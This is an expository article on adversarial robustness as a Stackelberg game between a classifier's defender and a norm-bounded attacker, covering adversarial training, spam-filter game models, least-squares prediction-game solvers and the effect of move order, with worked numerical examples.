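# Stackelberg games between attackers and defenders in adversarial robustness, and the norm-bounded perturbation problem

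## What game do attacker and defender play?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which can be made to give wrong answers by changes too small for a person to notice. A large part of that research treats the problem as a contest between two players. The defender builds and releases a model, then the attacker examines it and looks for the alteration that does the most harm. Game theorists call a contest with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. An attacker without limits could simply replace one picture with another, so researchers usually cap the size of the alteration, as measured by a mathematical norm.

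### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score, or logit, for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Training adjusts θ to make a loss function small on average over labeled examples.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For scores z₁, …, z_m and correct class y, it equals ln(Σ exp zᵢ) − z_y, which is close to zero when the correct score is much higher than the others and grows as the gap shrinks. A simpler quantity is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 3 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for horse. The margin is 2 and the cross-entropy is about 0.14. If an altered picture raises the dog score to 3.2 and leaves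 the others unchanged, the margin falls to −0.2, the cross-entropy rises to about 0.81, and the classifier now answers "dog".

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misclassifies it although its correct label has not changed. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet classified as a panda and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which matches the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The two photographs look the same to a human viewer, but the network classified the altered one as a gibbon. Its confidence was 57.7% for the panda and 99.3% for the gibbon, according to the caption in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture.

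Goodfellow and colleagues also produced errors like the panda's on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. By changing each pixel by up to 0.25, they raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A more elaborate network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Errors outside the laboratory can be more serious. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made a classifier mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

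Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes matter so much. The model's score is a weighted sum w·x of its inputs, so adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the score most by moving every input the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which grows with the number of inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by 0.07 with a hundred inputs and by about 105 with the roughly 150,000 pixel values of a modest photograph. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model can withstand noise and still be vulnerable to an attack. This calculation is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that deep networks fail for the same reason, and their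 main evidence is that perturbations derived from a linear approximation make those networks misclassify inputs too.

### How big is a perturbation?

A norm takes a perturbation, which is a list of numbers, and gives its size as a single number. Three norms are the most common in this field. The table applies them to δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0.12), a perturbation of an input with three coordinates.

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of δ | Shape of the ball in three dimensions |
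|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | 0.12 | cube |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.13 | sphere, with its interior |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.19 | octahedron |

The norm ball of budget ε is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. With a budget of 0.15, the δ in the table is a legal move under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not under ℓ1, so a claim of robustness "at 0.15" has no definite meaning unless it names the norm. The norms differ much more in high dimensions. A small colour image from CIFAR-10, another standard test set, has 3,072 pixel values. Changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.031, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96.

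Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the budget in the definition of an adversarial example is based on the assumption that changes that are small under the chosen measure do not alter the true class. The classifier should therefore not change its answer. The changes can still be visible; for example, a shift of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see on an MNIST digit, but people still read the digit without difficulty. Carlini and colleagues grant that norm bounds match real threats imperfectly, but defend them as precise enough to support principled work.

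### Leader and follower

A simple burglary example shows the order of moves. A guard has two warehouses to protect but can stand at only one each night. The north warehouse holds goods worth 3, and the south one holds goods worth 1. A burglar watches for some weeks, learns how often the guard stands at each, and then picks his target. If she always guards the north warehouse, he robs the south one and takes 1. If she instead chooses at random each night, going north with probability ¾, his expected take is 3 × ¼ = 0.75 from the north and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 from the south. She cannot reduce it below 0.75, because guarding the north more often would raise his expected take from the south, and guarding it less often would raise his expected take from the north.

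The guard is the leader, the player who commits to a move first. The burglar is the follower, who responds after seeing it. His best response is the target that serves him best given her schedule. "Always north" is a pure strategy, a single move, and the lottery is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over moves. The burglar observes the pattern of her movements but not the draw for the night of the burglary, which is also the standard assumption in *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016). Security agencies have used such games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes software based on them that schedules checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport.

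In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the best commitment she can, knowing that the follower will best-respond to it, and the follower does so. A Nash equilibrium applies to players who move at the same time, and is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In the warehouse game, both concepts give the guard the same lottery. If the burglar goes north one night in four, she loses 0.75 on average wherever she stands, and he gains 0.75 wherever he strikes, so neither has a reason to change. As Korzhyk and colleagues recall, the two concepts always give the same answer in finite two-player zero-sum games like this one, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

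In other games, commitment can be worth a good deal. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader earns one more from a than from b, whatever the follower does. When the players move simultaneously, she therefore plays a, his best response is c, and she gets 1. If she instead publicly commits to choosing between a and b by a fair coin toss, the follower expects 0.5 from either of his moves. If he breaks the tie in her favour by playing d, as is usually assumed, she averages 2.5. She gains from committing because he sees the commitment and responds to it.

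### The game as a formula

In the robustness game the defender leads by choosing the parameters θ. The attacker sees θ and responds with a perturbation δ from the norm ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the game the form that most later work has used:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

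Here x is an input, y its correct label, L the loss, and 𝔼 an average over the inputs the model will receive. The inner maximisation is the attacker's best response, which is the worst permitted change to each input. The defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing the parameters that make the average loss under those changes as small as possible. Training a model this way is called adversarial training.

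Suppose the defender can choose between two models. Model A has an average loss of 0.1 on untouched inputs and 2.0 under the worst permitted changes. Model B has average losses of 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. Ordinary training favours A because it minimises loss on untouched inputs, whereas the min–max rule picks B because it considers only the loss under the worst permitted changes.

The maximum sits inside the average, so the attacker sees each input and chooses a separate perturbation for it. A strategy for the attacker is a rule that assigns a δ to every input, which makes the attacker much stronger than one who must find a single perturbation for all inputs. The defender commits to one set of parameters. Unlike the guard, who makes a random draw each night, she has no draw to hide from the attacker, at least in this basic version.

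Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) explicitly treat the formula as a zero-sum Stackelberg game with the classifier as leader in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*. An equilibrium is then a θ that solves the outer problem, paired with the attacker's best response to it. A Nash equilibrium would instead require θ to be the defender's best choice against fixed perturbations, whereas in the Stackelberg game the attacker picks new perturbations for every θ the defender considers. The two notions coincide if swapping the minimum and the maximum leaves the value of the game unchanged, but this condition usually fails in the deep-learning games that Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*.

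### Robust loss and robust accuracy

The defender minimises the robust loss, which is the average loss under the worst permitted perturbations, but she usually cares about accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly without perturbation, and robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Accuracy changes in jumps and gives an optimiser no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy.

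A model with a lower surrogate loss can misclassify more inputs under attack. For example, suppose two models each classify the same two test inputs into two classes, and we measure their margins under the worst perturbation. Model A has a margin of 0.1 on both inputs, so its robust accuracy is 100% and its average cross-entropy is about 0.64. Model B has margins of 5 and −0.1, so its robust accuracy is only 50%, but its average cross-entropy is lower, at about 0.38.

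With more classes, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can also miss a perturbation that causes an error. With ten classes, for example, a perturbation that brings all nine wrong scores to just below the correct one gives a high cross-entropy but no error. Another perturbation, which lifts one wrong score slightly above the correct one and leaves the other eight far below, causes an error but gives a lower cross-entropy, so the attacker would prefer the first.

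Robust accuracy is also hard to measure, since "every allowed perturbation" covers far more cases than anyone can try. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred random samples are enough to estimate average performance, but not worst-case performance. An experimenter runs particular attacks and counts the inputs the model still classifies correctly, but a stronger attack might fool the model on some of those too, so the result is an upper limit on robust accuracy. This applies to the figures Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, when their best models kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Another approach is to find the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each input and average those distances. This measure needs no budget fixed in advance, but finding the smallest perturbation is just as hard.

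### What the threat model fixes

It is natural to treat the defender as the leader because a company trains a model, releases it and leaves it unchanged for some time. Attackers can study it during that time, by downloading it if the parameters are public or by sending it queries if they are not. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything but the key. A defence may still draw fresh random numbers for each input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. A defender who does this is like the guard with her lottery.

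Real attackers often know less than the follower in a Stackelberg game, who sees θ and responds perfectly. The same is true in physical security, where, as *The Mysteries of Security Games* points out, many attackers do little surveillance, and the Stackelberg model then fits poorly. A defender who wants a guarantee can still use the model, because an attacker with less information cannot do more damage than the follower. However, preparing for the stronger opponent may reduce clean accuracy.

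The attacker's knowledge is one part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and may do. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, while one with black-box access can at most query it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "harmless" for a malicious program. The formula above describes the untargeted case. The norm and the budget determine what the attacker may do.

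Stating all this in advance makes a claim of robustness testable. If a defender claims robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.5, a successful attack within that bound refutes the claim. An attack outside that bound may show that the defence has little practical use, but, as Carlini and colleagues insist, it does not refute the claim.

The formula also assumes that the attacker acts only once the model is in use. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and list it separately from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. An attacker who corrupts the training data moves before the defender chooses θ and changes the examples she will use to choose it, which makes this a different game with the attacker as leader.

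## Where do leader–follower models of attacks on classifiers come from?

The robustness game grew out of spam filtering. Early filters often used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from an email's words. Words like "free" raise the spam score, and words common in ordinary mail lower it. Spammers soon learned to add ordinary words until the total fell below the filter's threshold. They wanted to make money, and every change to a message cost them something, so the first game models gave the attacker its own payoffs and a cost for each change.

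### Paying to get past a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between a spam filter and a spammer as a game. In the experiments, the filter gains 1 for each correct decision and loses 1 for each spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks, depending on the experiment. The spammer gains 20 for each message that gets through and, in the simplest set-up, loses 1 for each word he adds.

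The spammer's best response is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and to make them if they cost less than he would gain. In general this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues approximate the answer by rounding the scores. If every added word costs the same, the spammer adds the most innocent-looking words first.

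The filter then adapts to this plan. For each incoming message, it finds the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. An email becomes suspicious if it barely passes the old filter and would fail without one of its innocent words, because a spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops once the message passes.

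Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, plain naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before any manipulation and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, plain naive Bayes missed 408 and the adapted filter missed 164. Real filters would probably do worse, because this one was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's payoffs and method, and the spammer believed he still faced plain naive Bayes.

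The defender does not yet lead in this game. Gao and colleagues class it as simultaneous, but in the version that Dalvi and colleagues solved, the players take turns and the filter moves last. They proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in a special case, where each change either costs one unit or is impossible, and left the general question open. When the two sides kept taking turns, the filter's utility oscillated between two values. The filter came to treat the words the spammer added as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while the filter treated them as innocent again.

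### The filter commits first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the spam filter the leader. They objected to the usual worst-case models because these assume that the spammer wants to hurt the filter, but his profit is not simply the reverse of the filter's accuracy. Nash models, the other usual alternative, assume that he chooses without seeing the filter, and they objected that he can probe it with test messages.

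Each email i is a vector xᵢ with label yᵢ, and the filter gives it the score w·xᵢ, where a high score means spam. The sender changes xᵢ to x′ᵢ. With n training emails, the two players minimise these costs:

$$\text{defender:}\quad \sum_i c_i\,\ell_D(w\cdot x'_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{sender:}\quad \sum_i k_i\,\ell_A(w\cdot x'_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i\|x'_i-x_i\|^2$$

The losses ℓ_D and ℓ_A can be quite different, and the weights c and k set how much each email matters to each player. The number ρ_A sets the sender's penalty for changing emails, while ρ_D penalizes large weights in the filter. "The sender" is everyone who sends email, honest or not, treated as a single player.

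The defender chooses the classifier parameters w that minimise her objective, given that the attacker will respond with the modified inputs x′ᵢ that minimise his. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested in another. If the attacker has several equally good responses, Brückner and Scheffer assume he picks the one that is worst for the defender, whereas the usual assumption is that he picks the one that is best for her. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all the functions are linear.

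Brückner and Scheffer make the problem manageable by assuming that the sender can move a feature vector anywhere and that his loss is smooth and convex. Each email then has a single best response, x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, because movement at right angles to w costs him something without changing the score. The response to a filter with hundreds of thousands of word features therefore comes down to one number per email, and τᵢ satisfies

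$$\tau_i=-\frac{n}{\rho_A}\,k_i\,\ell_A'\!\left(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\;y_i\right).$$

This equation replaces the inner optimisation. The remaining problem is still not convex, so a standard solver finds a local optimum, which may not be the global one. The assumption of free movement also fits email poorly, because a word is either present or absent.

They tested the filters on four email collections. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, repeated this 20 times, and tested on the later mail in date order. In one version of the game, the sender has a logistic loss, so he gains from a lower score but gains less and less once it is low. In the worst-case version, he wants to raise the filter's loss. The table counts the comparisons in which one method scored significantly better than another on the F-measure, which combines the share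 of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags.

| Opponent | Logistic game, wins–losses | Worst-case game, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 69–6 | 50–8 |
| Logistic regression | 57–5 | 29–0 |
| SVM trained for feature scaling | 30–18 | 10–39 |
| Nash version of logistic regression | 16–14 | 2–57 |
| Stackelberg game, sender with linear loss | 23–10 | 17–46 |

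The logistic game also beat the worst-case game, 48 to 9, so giving the sender a goal of his own clearly helped. The effect of the order of moves is less clear, because the logistic game barely beat the Nash method, which assumes simultaneous moves. The experiment could not properly test the value of commitment, because the emails were older than the filters and no sender had responded to them. The results show how well each model predicted the general drift of spam. On a collection that covered only about three months, most of the methods performed about the same.

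When the penalty for changing words was low, the simulated senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one. When the penalty was 256 times higher, they changed fewer than two words per spam message and almost none in legitimate mail. Legitimate senders changed little because they had little to gain, although no rule in the model required them to leave their messages alone.

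### Several kinds of attacker

A spam filter may face many spammers who use different methods. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) reports that a classifier built for attackers with complete freedom is too quick to label inputs malicious, and loses accuracy when the real attacks are mild. Zhou and Kantarcioglu had proposed a remedy in 2016 called a nested Stackelberg game.

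The lower level contains several ordinary Stackelberg games, each between the learner and a single attacker. Solving them gives the learner a set of classifiers, such as one for aggressive attackers and another for cautious ones. These classifiers are her pure strategies in the upper-level game, where she does not know which type of attacker she will face. She chooses a probability for each classifier and makes a fresh draw for each prediction, like the guard with two warehouses.

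Finding the best probabilities is NP-hard too. Zhou and colleagues point to a solver that Paruchuri and colleagues developed for security patrols. It treats the task as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* later applied the nested game to deep networks.

### A version with an exact solution

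The leader's problem becomes much easier when both players have squared losses. Suppose the learner predicts a number w·x, such as a customer's insurance costs, and the true value is y. The customer wants the prediction to be z, and pays γ times the squared distance he moves. He chooses x′ to minimise

$$(w\cdot x'-z)^2+\gamma\|x'-x\|^2.$$

Only movement along w affects the prediction, so x′ = x + tw for some number t. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t = (z − w·x)/(γ + ‖w‖²), and therefore

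$$x'=x+\frac{z-w\cdot x}{\gamma+\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

If x = (½, ½), w = (1, 1), z = 0 and γ = 2, the prediction on the unmodified input is 1 and ‖w‖² = 2, so t = −¼. The attacker moves to (¼, ¼), which lowers the prediction to 0.5. His total loss is 0.5, with 0.25 from the remaining gap and 0.25 from the movement. It would be 1 if he stayed put or moved far enough to bring the prediction to 0.

The manipulated prediction is always a weighted average of w·x and z, with weights γ and ‖w‖², so larger parameters give the attacker more influence. If the true value in the example is 1, the learner cannot do better by exaggerating her prediction. With w = (2, 2), the prediction before manipulation is 2, but the attacker lowers it to 0.4. With w = (½, ½), it also ends at 0.4, so (1, 1) is her best commitment. If γ drops to 0.5, (½, ½) is better for her than (1, 1), because the manipulated prediction is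 0.25 instead of 0.2.

With many examples, the learner minimises the sum of squared gaps between the manipulated predictions and the true values. Substituting the formula for x′ removes the inner problem. The resulting problem involves ratios of quadratic functions and is not convex, but it has enough structure for a solver to find the global optimum.

In 2020, Bishop and colleagues published a bisection method that solved a series of semidefinite programs, which are convex problems that require a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) showed that solving a single semidefinite program of almost the same size always yields an optimal w. It then reduced this program to a second-order cone program, which solvers handle much faster. Setting up the cone program still requires a spectral decomposition, which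 finds all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with about as many rows as there are features.

*Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) avoided the decomposition through a change of variables. With α = ‖w‖²/γ, define

$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

The squares of these new variables always add up to 1. In the example α = 1, so w̃ is about (0.71, 0.71) and α̃ is 0. The learner's task becomes an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on the unit sphere. Apart from logarithmic factors, getting within ε of the optimum takes time that grows as N/√ε, where N is the number of nonzero entries in the data, so cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes roughly ten times as long.

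*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) proposed another solver for the sphere problem. The solver keeps two copies of the unknown vector, one on the sphere and one free. In each round, it solves a linear system for the free copy, projects the result onto the sphere, and updates a correction that pulls the two copies together. The matrix in the linear system never changes, so the solver factorises it only once.

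Wei and colleagues prove that the method approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, and conclude that these points are globally optimal. That conclusion does not follow on a sphere in general. For example, if the task is to find the point on a sphere closest to a target outside it, the farthest point also satisfies the first-order conditions. In their experiments on three real data sets, however, the objective values differed from those of the cone program by less than one part in ten thousand.

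The timings below, in seconds, come from their tests on synthetic data. LTRSR is an older iterative solver for the sphere problem.

| Data | Examples | Features | Cone program | LTRSR | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 15,000 | 30,000 | 342.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Sparse | 30,000 | 30,000 | 432.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Sparse | 90,000 | 30,000 | 489.8 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Dense | 5,000 | 10,000 | 27.2 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
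| Dense | 20,000 | 10,000 | 31.1 | 16.1 | 16.5 |

The large speedup came from reformulating the problem on a sphere, and the newest method beats LTRSR only in some cases. All these solvers require a linear predictor and squared losses, so they do not apply to neural networks.

### From a price to a limit

Gao and colleagues note that most of the early work used linear models, with spam as the main application. When researchers turned to deep networks and images, they mostly changed two assumptions. The attacker no longer incurs a penalty for changing an input, but cannot move it farther than ε. The attacker also maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes, so the min–max formula needs only one loss function.

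Neither idea was new. Brückner and Scheffer cite a 2003 report by El Ghaoui and colleagues, who minimised a classifier's worst-case loss when each input could lie anywhere in a box around its recorded value (an ℓ∞ ball if the box's sides are equal).

If changing an input carries a penalty for the attacker, the game is not zero-sum even when he otherwise cares only about raising the defender's loss, because she does not gain what he loses through the penalty. Letting him change the input freely within a ball removes the penalty and makes such a game zero-sum. For images, a limit is also easier to set than a penalty. Setting a penalty for changing a pixel requires knowing what the attacker earns and spends, whereas setting a limit only requires judging how far an image can move before its correct label might change.

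If an attacker's best perturbation under a penalty on size has size r, it is also his best perturbation under a limit of r. Any other perturbation within that limit would carry no greater penalty, so he would have chosen it if it did more damage. For example, if the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model gains 20 when a message gets through and loses 1 for each word he adds, he will add up to 20 words, so the same messages get through as under a limit of 20 words.

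The reverse can fail, because a limit on perturbation size may have no matching penalty. Suppose that a perturbation of size d raises the loss by d², that d can be at most 1, and that the attacker incurs a fixed penalty per unit of distance. If the penalty is below 1, he chooses d = 1, and if it is above 1, he chooses d = 0. A limit of 0.5 makes him choose d = 0.5, but no penalty does. The loss of a deep network can curve in this way too, so the same problem can arise there.

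For their worst-case game, Brückner and Scheffer replace the penalty on movement with a fixed limit on how far each email can move, and call the two forms equivalent. That claim is too strong, because the limit that matches a given penalty depends on the input and on the model. In the least-squares example, the attacker moved the point (½, ½) by about 0.354 at γ = 2. To show the difference, the table compares this attacker with one who can move the point up to that distance without penalty. Both want a prediction of 0.

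| Input | w | Honest prediction | After priced attack | After limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1½, 1½) | (1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| (½, ½) | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The two attackers respond in the same way only in the first row, where w = (1, 1). In the second, the priced attacker moves three times as far as in the first, because he has more to gain. The last row matters most to the leader, because if the true value is 1, doubling her parameters completely cancels the limited attack but makes her worse off against the priced attacker. The two games therefore have different Stackelberg equilibria.

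Giving the follower goals of his own helped most in Brückner and Scheffer's experiments, and the norm-bounded game leaves those goals out. But a defender who solves the norm-bounded game has a bound on her loss that holds whatever the attacker wants, as long as his perturbations stay inside the norm ball.

### Deep-learning games in which the attacker leads

Some work on deep networks kept the attacker's penalty for changing data and the separate goals of attacker and defender. Examples include *Adversarial Deep Learning with Stackelberg Games* (Sreevallabh Chivukula, Yang and Liu, 2019) and *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 paper makes the attacker the leader and an image classifier the follower.

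In the 2021 model, the attacker first encodes the images with a variational autoencoder, a network that summarises data as means and variances. The attacker then looks for useful changes to these numbers by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse step to avoid getting stuck. The classifier retrains on the altered images, and the two repeat the process until the attacker's payoff stops rising. This payoff rewards the classifier's errors and penalises manipulation. Chivukula and colleagues report that the retrained classifier resisted attacks better than the other methods they compared.

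Brückner and Scheffer had already objected to earlier spam models in which the attacker moves first. If the attacker reveals how the data will change before the learner commits to a model, the learner only has to solve an ordinary training problem on the changed data. This order suits poisoning, which is how Chivukula and colleagues describe their attack, but not evasion.

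## Does it matter who moves first?

In the norm-bounded game, the defender reveals her model before the attacker acts, which could hurt her in two ways. There might be no best model to reveal, because any model could be improved slightly. Even if there is a best model, it might do much worse than it would against an attacker who had to act without seeing it. Gao and colleagues examine both possibilities for deep networks. Others have asked whether the defender can protect herself by choosing among several models at random.

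### A best commitment exists

Gao and colleagues let the defender choose any network of a given width and depth, with every parameter between −E and E for a fixed E. The rest of the game follows the min–max formula.

Without the cap on the parameters, the defender may have no best choice. Suppose a two-class classifier has a margin of w on every input, even under attack, and the defender can set w. Her cross-entropy is about 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. It keeps falling as w grows but never reaches zero, so a larger w is always better. With a cap of 10, her best choice is w = 10.

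Once there is a cap, a Stackelberg equilibrium exists because the loss is continuous. For a fixed network, the loss varies continuously with the perturbation, and the norm ball is closed and bounded, so each input has a worst perturbation. A small change in the parameters changes the loss on every perturbed input only slightly, so the worst-case loss also changes only slightly. The defender is therefore minimising a continuous function over a closed and bounded set, and such a function always reaches its minimum. The parameters at that minimum solve the min–max problem exactly, which gives the equilibrium.

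The theorem gives no method for finding these parameters. Adversarial training uses gradient steps and may stop at a network much worse than the global optimum. The equilibrium is also specific to one architecture, perturbation budget and data distribution. Gao and colleagues note that a wider and deeper architecture can only lower the best achievable robust loss, and that a larger budget can only raise it, but the theorem does not quantify either effect. If the architecture is weak, even its best network may fail on most inputs.

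### The margin loss and robust accuracy

A network with the lowest robust loss need not have the highest robust accuracy. Gao and colleagues claim that it does if the payoff is the margin loss, which is the negative of the margin, but their proof works only for the attacker, not the defender.

A classifier labels an input correctly under every permitted perturbation exactly when the input's smallest margin in the norm ball is positive. An attacker who maximises the margin loss finds that smallest margin and therefore finds an error whenever one exists, whereas an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss one.

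The defender, however, minimises an average of margin losses, so a large margin on one input can make up for an error on another. The proof assumes that the network with the lowest average loss also makes the fewest errors, but a small example shows that it may not. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, with a class A input at 0.6 and a class B input at 0.4, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.05. The classifier is linear, and its score for A exceeds its score for B by ax + b, where a and b each lie between −10 and 10. If a is positive, the attacker moves the inputs towards each other, to 0.55 and 0.45. The margins are then 0.55a + b for the A input and −0.45a − b for the B input, and their average is 0.05a. Because b cancels out, the defender's best choice is a = 10 with any allowed value of b.

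| b | Worst margin, A input | Worst margin, B input | Average | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Both rows are Stackelberg equilibria under the margin loss, but only one has the highest robust accuracy. The margin loss is therefore a good objective for the attacker, but a defender who wants the fewest errors would have to minimize the error count directly. On a finite training set, some network achieves the lowest count because the count can take only finitely many values, but the defender cannot search for that network with gradient steps.

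If no worst-case margin is exactly zero, a small enough change in the parameters doesn't change the sign of any margin, so robust accuracy on the training set stays the same. Gao and colleagues conclude that a defender can raise clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. They trained two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the margin loss and ε = 8/255, then retrained them with the ordinary loss, letting the parameters change by at most 1%, 2% or 3%. The table gives accuracies in percent before retraining and after retraining with the 3% limit.

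| | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 45.718 | 46.828 | 29.018 | 28.958 |
| Network 2 | 72.156 | 75.408 | 40.080 | 40.060 |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.11 points for the smaller network and 3.252 points for the larger one. Gao and colleagues give the larger network's gain as 2.252 points in their text, which disagrees with their table and is probably a slip. They also call the starting robust accuracies maximal, but these came from ordinary training runs, and the experiment doesn't show that either network had reached the maximum for its architecture.

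A defender can also combine the two goals from the start by minimising the robust loss plus a small multiple of the ordinary loss. The resulting network cannot have a lower robust loss than the network that minimises robust loss alone, since that network already has the minimum. It also cannot have a higher ordinary loss, because then the other network would have a smaller combined loss and the defender would have chosen it.

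### Three orders of play

To see what the defender loses by going first, Gao and colleagues compare three versions of the game on a finite training set. The defender moves first, the attacker moves first, or they move at the same time and may randomise. A small matrix of losses illustrates the difference. The defender picks a row and wants a low number, and the attacker picks a column and wants a high one. With their constant a set to 0.5, the matrix is:

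| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 0 |

If the defender moves first, the attacker answers row 1 with column 1 and row 2 with column 2, so the defender's loss is 0 whichever row she picks. If the attacker moves first, the defender answers column 1 with row 2, for a loss of −1, and column 2 with row 1, for a loss of −0.5. The attacker therefore picks column 2, which gives her the higher loss of −0.5.

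If the defender and attacker move at the same time, no pair of single moves is stable, because one player can always gain by switching. Suppose the defender plays row 1 with probability ⅔. Column 1 then gives an expected loss of ⅓ × (−1) = −⅓, and column 2 gives ⅔ × (−0.5) = −⅓, so the attacker cannot gain by favouring either column. If the attacker plays column 1 with probability ⅓, both rows also give the defender −⅓, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

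The defender's loss is thus 0 when she leads, −⅓ when the players move together and −0.5 when the attacker leads. In every version of the training game that Gao and colleagues consider, her loss is highest when she leads and lowest when he leads, with ties possible. When the players move together, the defender can still use the model she would have picked as leader. The attacker can do no more damage to that model without seeing it than he could after seeing it, so her loss is no higher than when she leads. Likewise, the attacker can still use the perturbations he would have picked as leader, so her loss is no lower than when he leads.

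Committing helped the leader in the example from Korzhyk and colleagues, but here it can only hurt her, because one player's gain is the other's loss and each leader must commit to a single move. The loss disappears if she can commit to probabilities over her moves instead. A defender who announces that she will play row 1 with probability ⅔, but keeps the draw secret, still gets −⅓ when she moves first.

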